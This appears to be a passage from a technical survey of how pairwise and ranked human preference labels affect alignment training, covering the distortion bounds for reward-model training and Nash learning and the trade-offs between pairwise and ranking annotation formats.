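Even a developer who cares only about average utility can go wrong with pairwise labels. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio, across populations, of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility of the rule's choice. A distortion of 2 means the rule always achieves at least half of the highest achievable average utility.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for annotators whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each annotator prefers x to y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), where u is her own utility and a larger η means more reliable choices. They prove that with one comparison per annotator and many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

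(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

however many annotators there are. For large η this is about η/2.

The proof relies on a minority with strong preferences. Suppose η is 5 and a fifth of the annotators value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other response at about 0.1. Members of the minority choose a over another response 99.3 percent of the time, and members of the majority do so 37.7 percent of the time. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the choice probability only four times as far from one half. Since the majority is four times as large, a wins exactly half of its comparisons overall, as does every other response. Yet a has an average utility of 0.20, compared with about 0.08 for the others. The labels don't distinguish a from the other responses, so with many responses a rule will almost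 always return one whose average utility is about 2.5 times lower.

Nash learning, which trains towards a maximal lottery, matches the lower bound exactly. Reward-model training ends up at the Borda winner if nothing holds the model back, and its distortion is higher. Gölz and colleagues show that it grows at least in proportion to η, and never exceeds the square of the Nash figure:

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning, and the best any rule can guarantee | Upper bound for a reward model |
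| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The gap can become much larger when the developer limits how far the model may drift from a base model. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular response c that the base model almost never returns. The reward model then scores a and b mainly by how each does against c, and it can rank b above a even when a has far higher average utility. If the drift limit rules out c, training then favors b, and the distortion of reward-model training can grow exponentially with η. Nash learning keeps its guarantee because it compares the model with every alternative that the limit allows, including the best one.

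These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires a large mismatch between the compared responses and those the base model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward-model training can be without that mismatch. In the subtitle of a 2026 paper on the same subject, Haghtalab, Kazusato Oko and other co-authors call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

Ge and colleagues show that one comparison per annotator is enough to maximise average utility. This does not contradict the lower bound, because they assume that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall, which rules out a minority that cares ten times as much. Without such an assumption, nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also states. Rescaling every annotator's ratings to the same range relies on a similar assumption.

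#### When more labels per person help

With two or more comparisons per annotator, a rule could sometimes find the minority's favourite. In the example above, if each person's two choices are independent given her utilities, about 31 percent of annotators who compare a with two other responses choose a both times. The figure is 25 percent for every other response.

However, these links help only if the rule uses them. Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound still holds for any rule that, given m responses, assigns a probability of at most 1/m to a response that loses to every other by majority. The Borda count and maximal lotteries both meet this condition, so extra labels per person don't improve the worst case for reward-model training or Nash learning. The same is true when a developer collects rankings of several responses and trains on the pooled pairs, because these methods don't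 use the extra information in the rankings.

Longer rankings also do not measure how strong preferences are. If annotators always choose the response they value more, even complete rankings leave a distortion that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of responses, whatever rule is used. Noise helps because people make more mistakes when they care less. If one annotator could compare the same pair many times with independent errors, the frequency of her choices would reveal the difference in her utilities. Response times might be easier to collect. Halpern and colleagues cite two 2026 papers on how the time an annotator takes can indicate the strength of her preference, information that is missing from an ordinary label.

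### The case for pairs

Comparing two responses is easier for an annotator than ranking a list, because she has to keep only two in mind and does not have to order many similar ones. If nine responses are about equally good, a forced ranking turns her arbitrary choices into 36 pairwise labels that look perfectly consistent. People also seem least reliable when responses are close in quality, as in the repeated comparisons described under numerical ratings.

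A pairwise form that doesn't accept ties forces the same arbitrary choices, and the standard Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, extend the model to include them because the standard version can perform poorly when ties are frequent. They too call these preferences "ternary", meaning a win, a loss or a tie between two responses, whereas Chidambaram and colleagues' argument concerns feedback on more than one pair.

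Pairs may take annotators more work per label. Sorting nine responses takes at least 19 comparisons in the worst case, and the resulting ranking gives 36 pairwise labels. The annotator reads nine responses, while 36 separate pairs would contain 72. Ouyang and colleagues said they used rankings for speed.

The team's results also suggest that 36 labels from one ranking are less useful than 36 separate ones. When they shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, each response appeared in several pairs, and the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from a ranking together prevented the overfitting and gave much better accuracy on new comparisons. The team did not train a second model on separately collected pairs, so this is direct evidence only about how to train on rankings.

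Evidence on agreement is just as indirect. The InstructGPT annotators, who ranked outputs, agreed about 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues cite the same figure for researchers in an earlier project on text summaries, which used pairs. These results don't suggest that ranking lowers agreement, but the tasks and the people were different. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues report that their approach improved predictions of individual preferences on several real datasets. That supports longer comparisons for personalisation, which is a different goal from training one model for everybody.

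A fair comparison of the formats would give both the same total annotation time, but the better choice would still depend on what the developer wants to learn. If 60 percent of a population prefers a to b, a sample of 100 annotators estimates that share with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Having each annotator rank seven more responses does not make this estimate more precise. Asking 400 people to label that one pair would halve the error, but it would not show how their other preferences are related.
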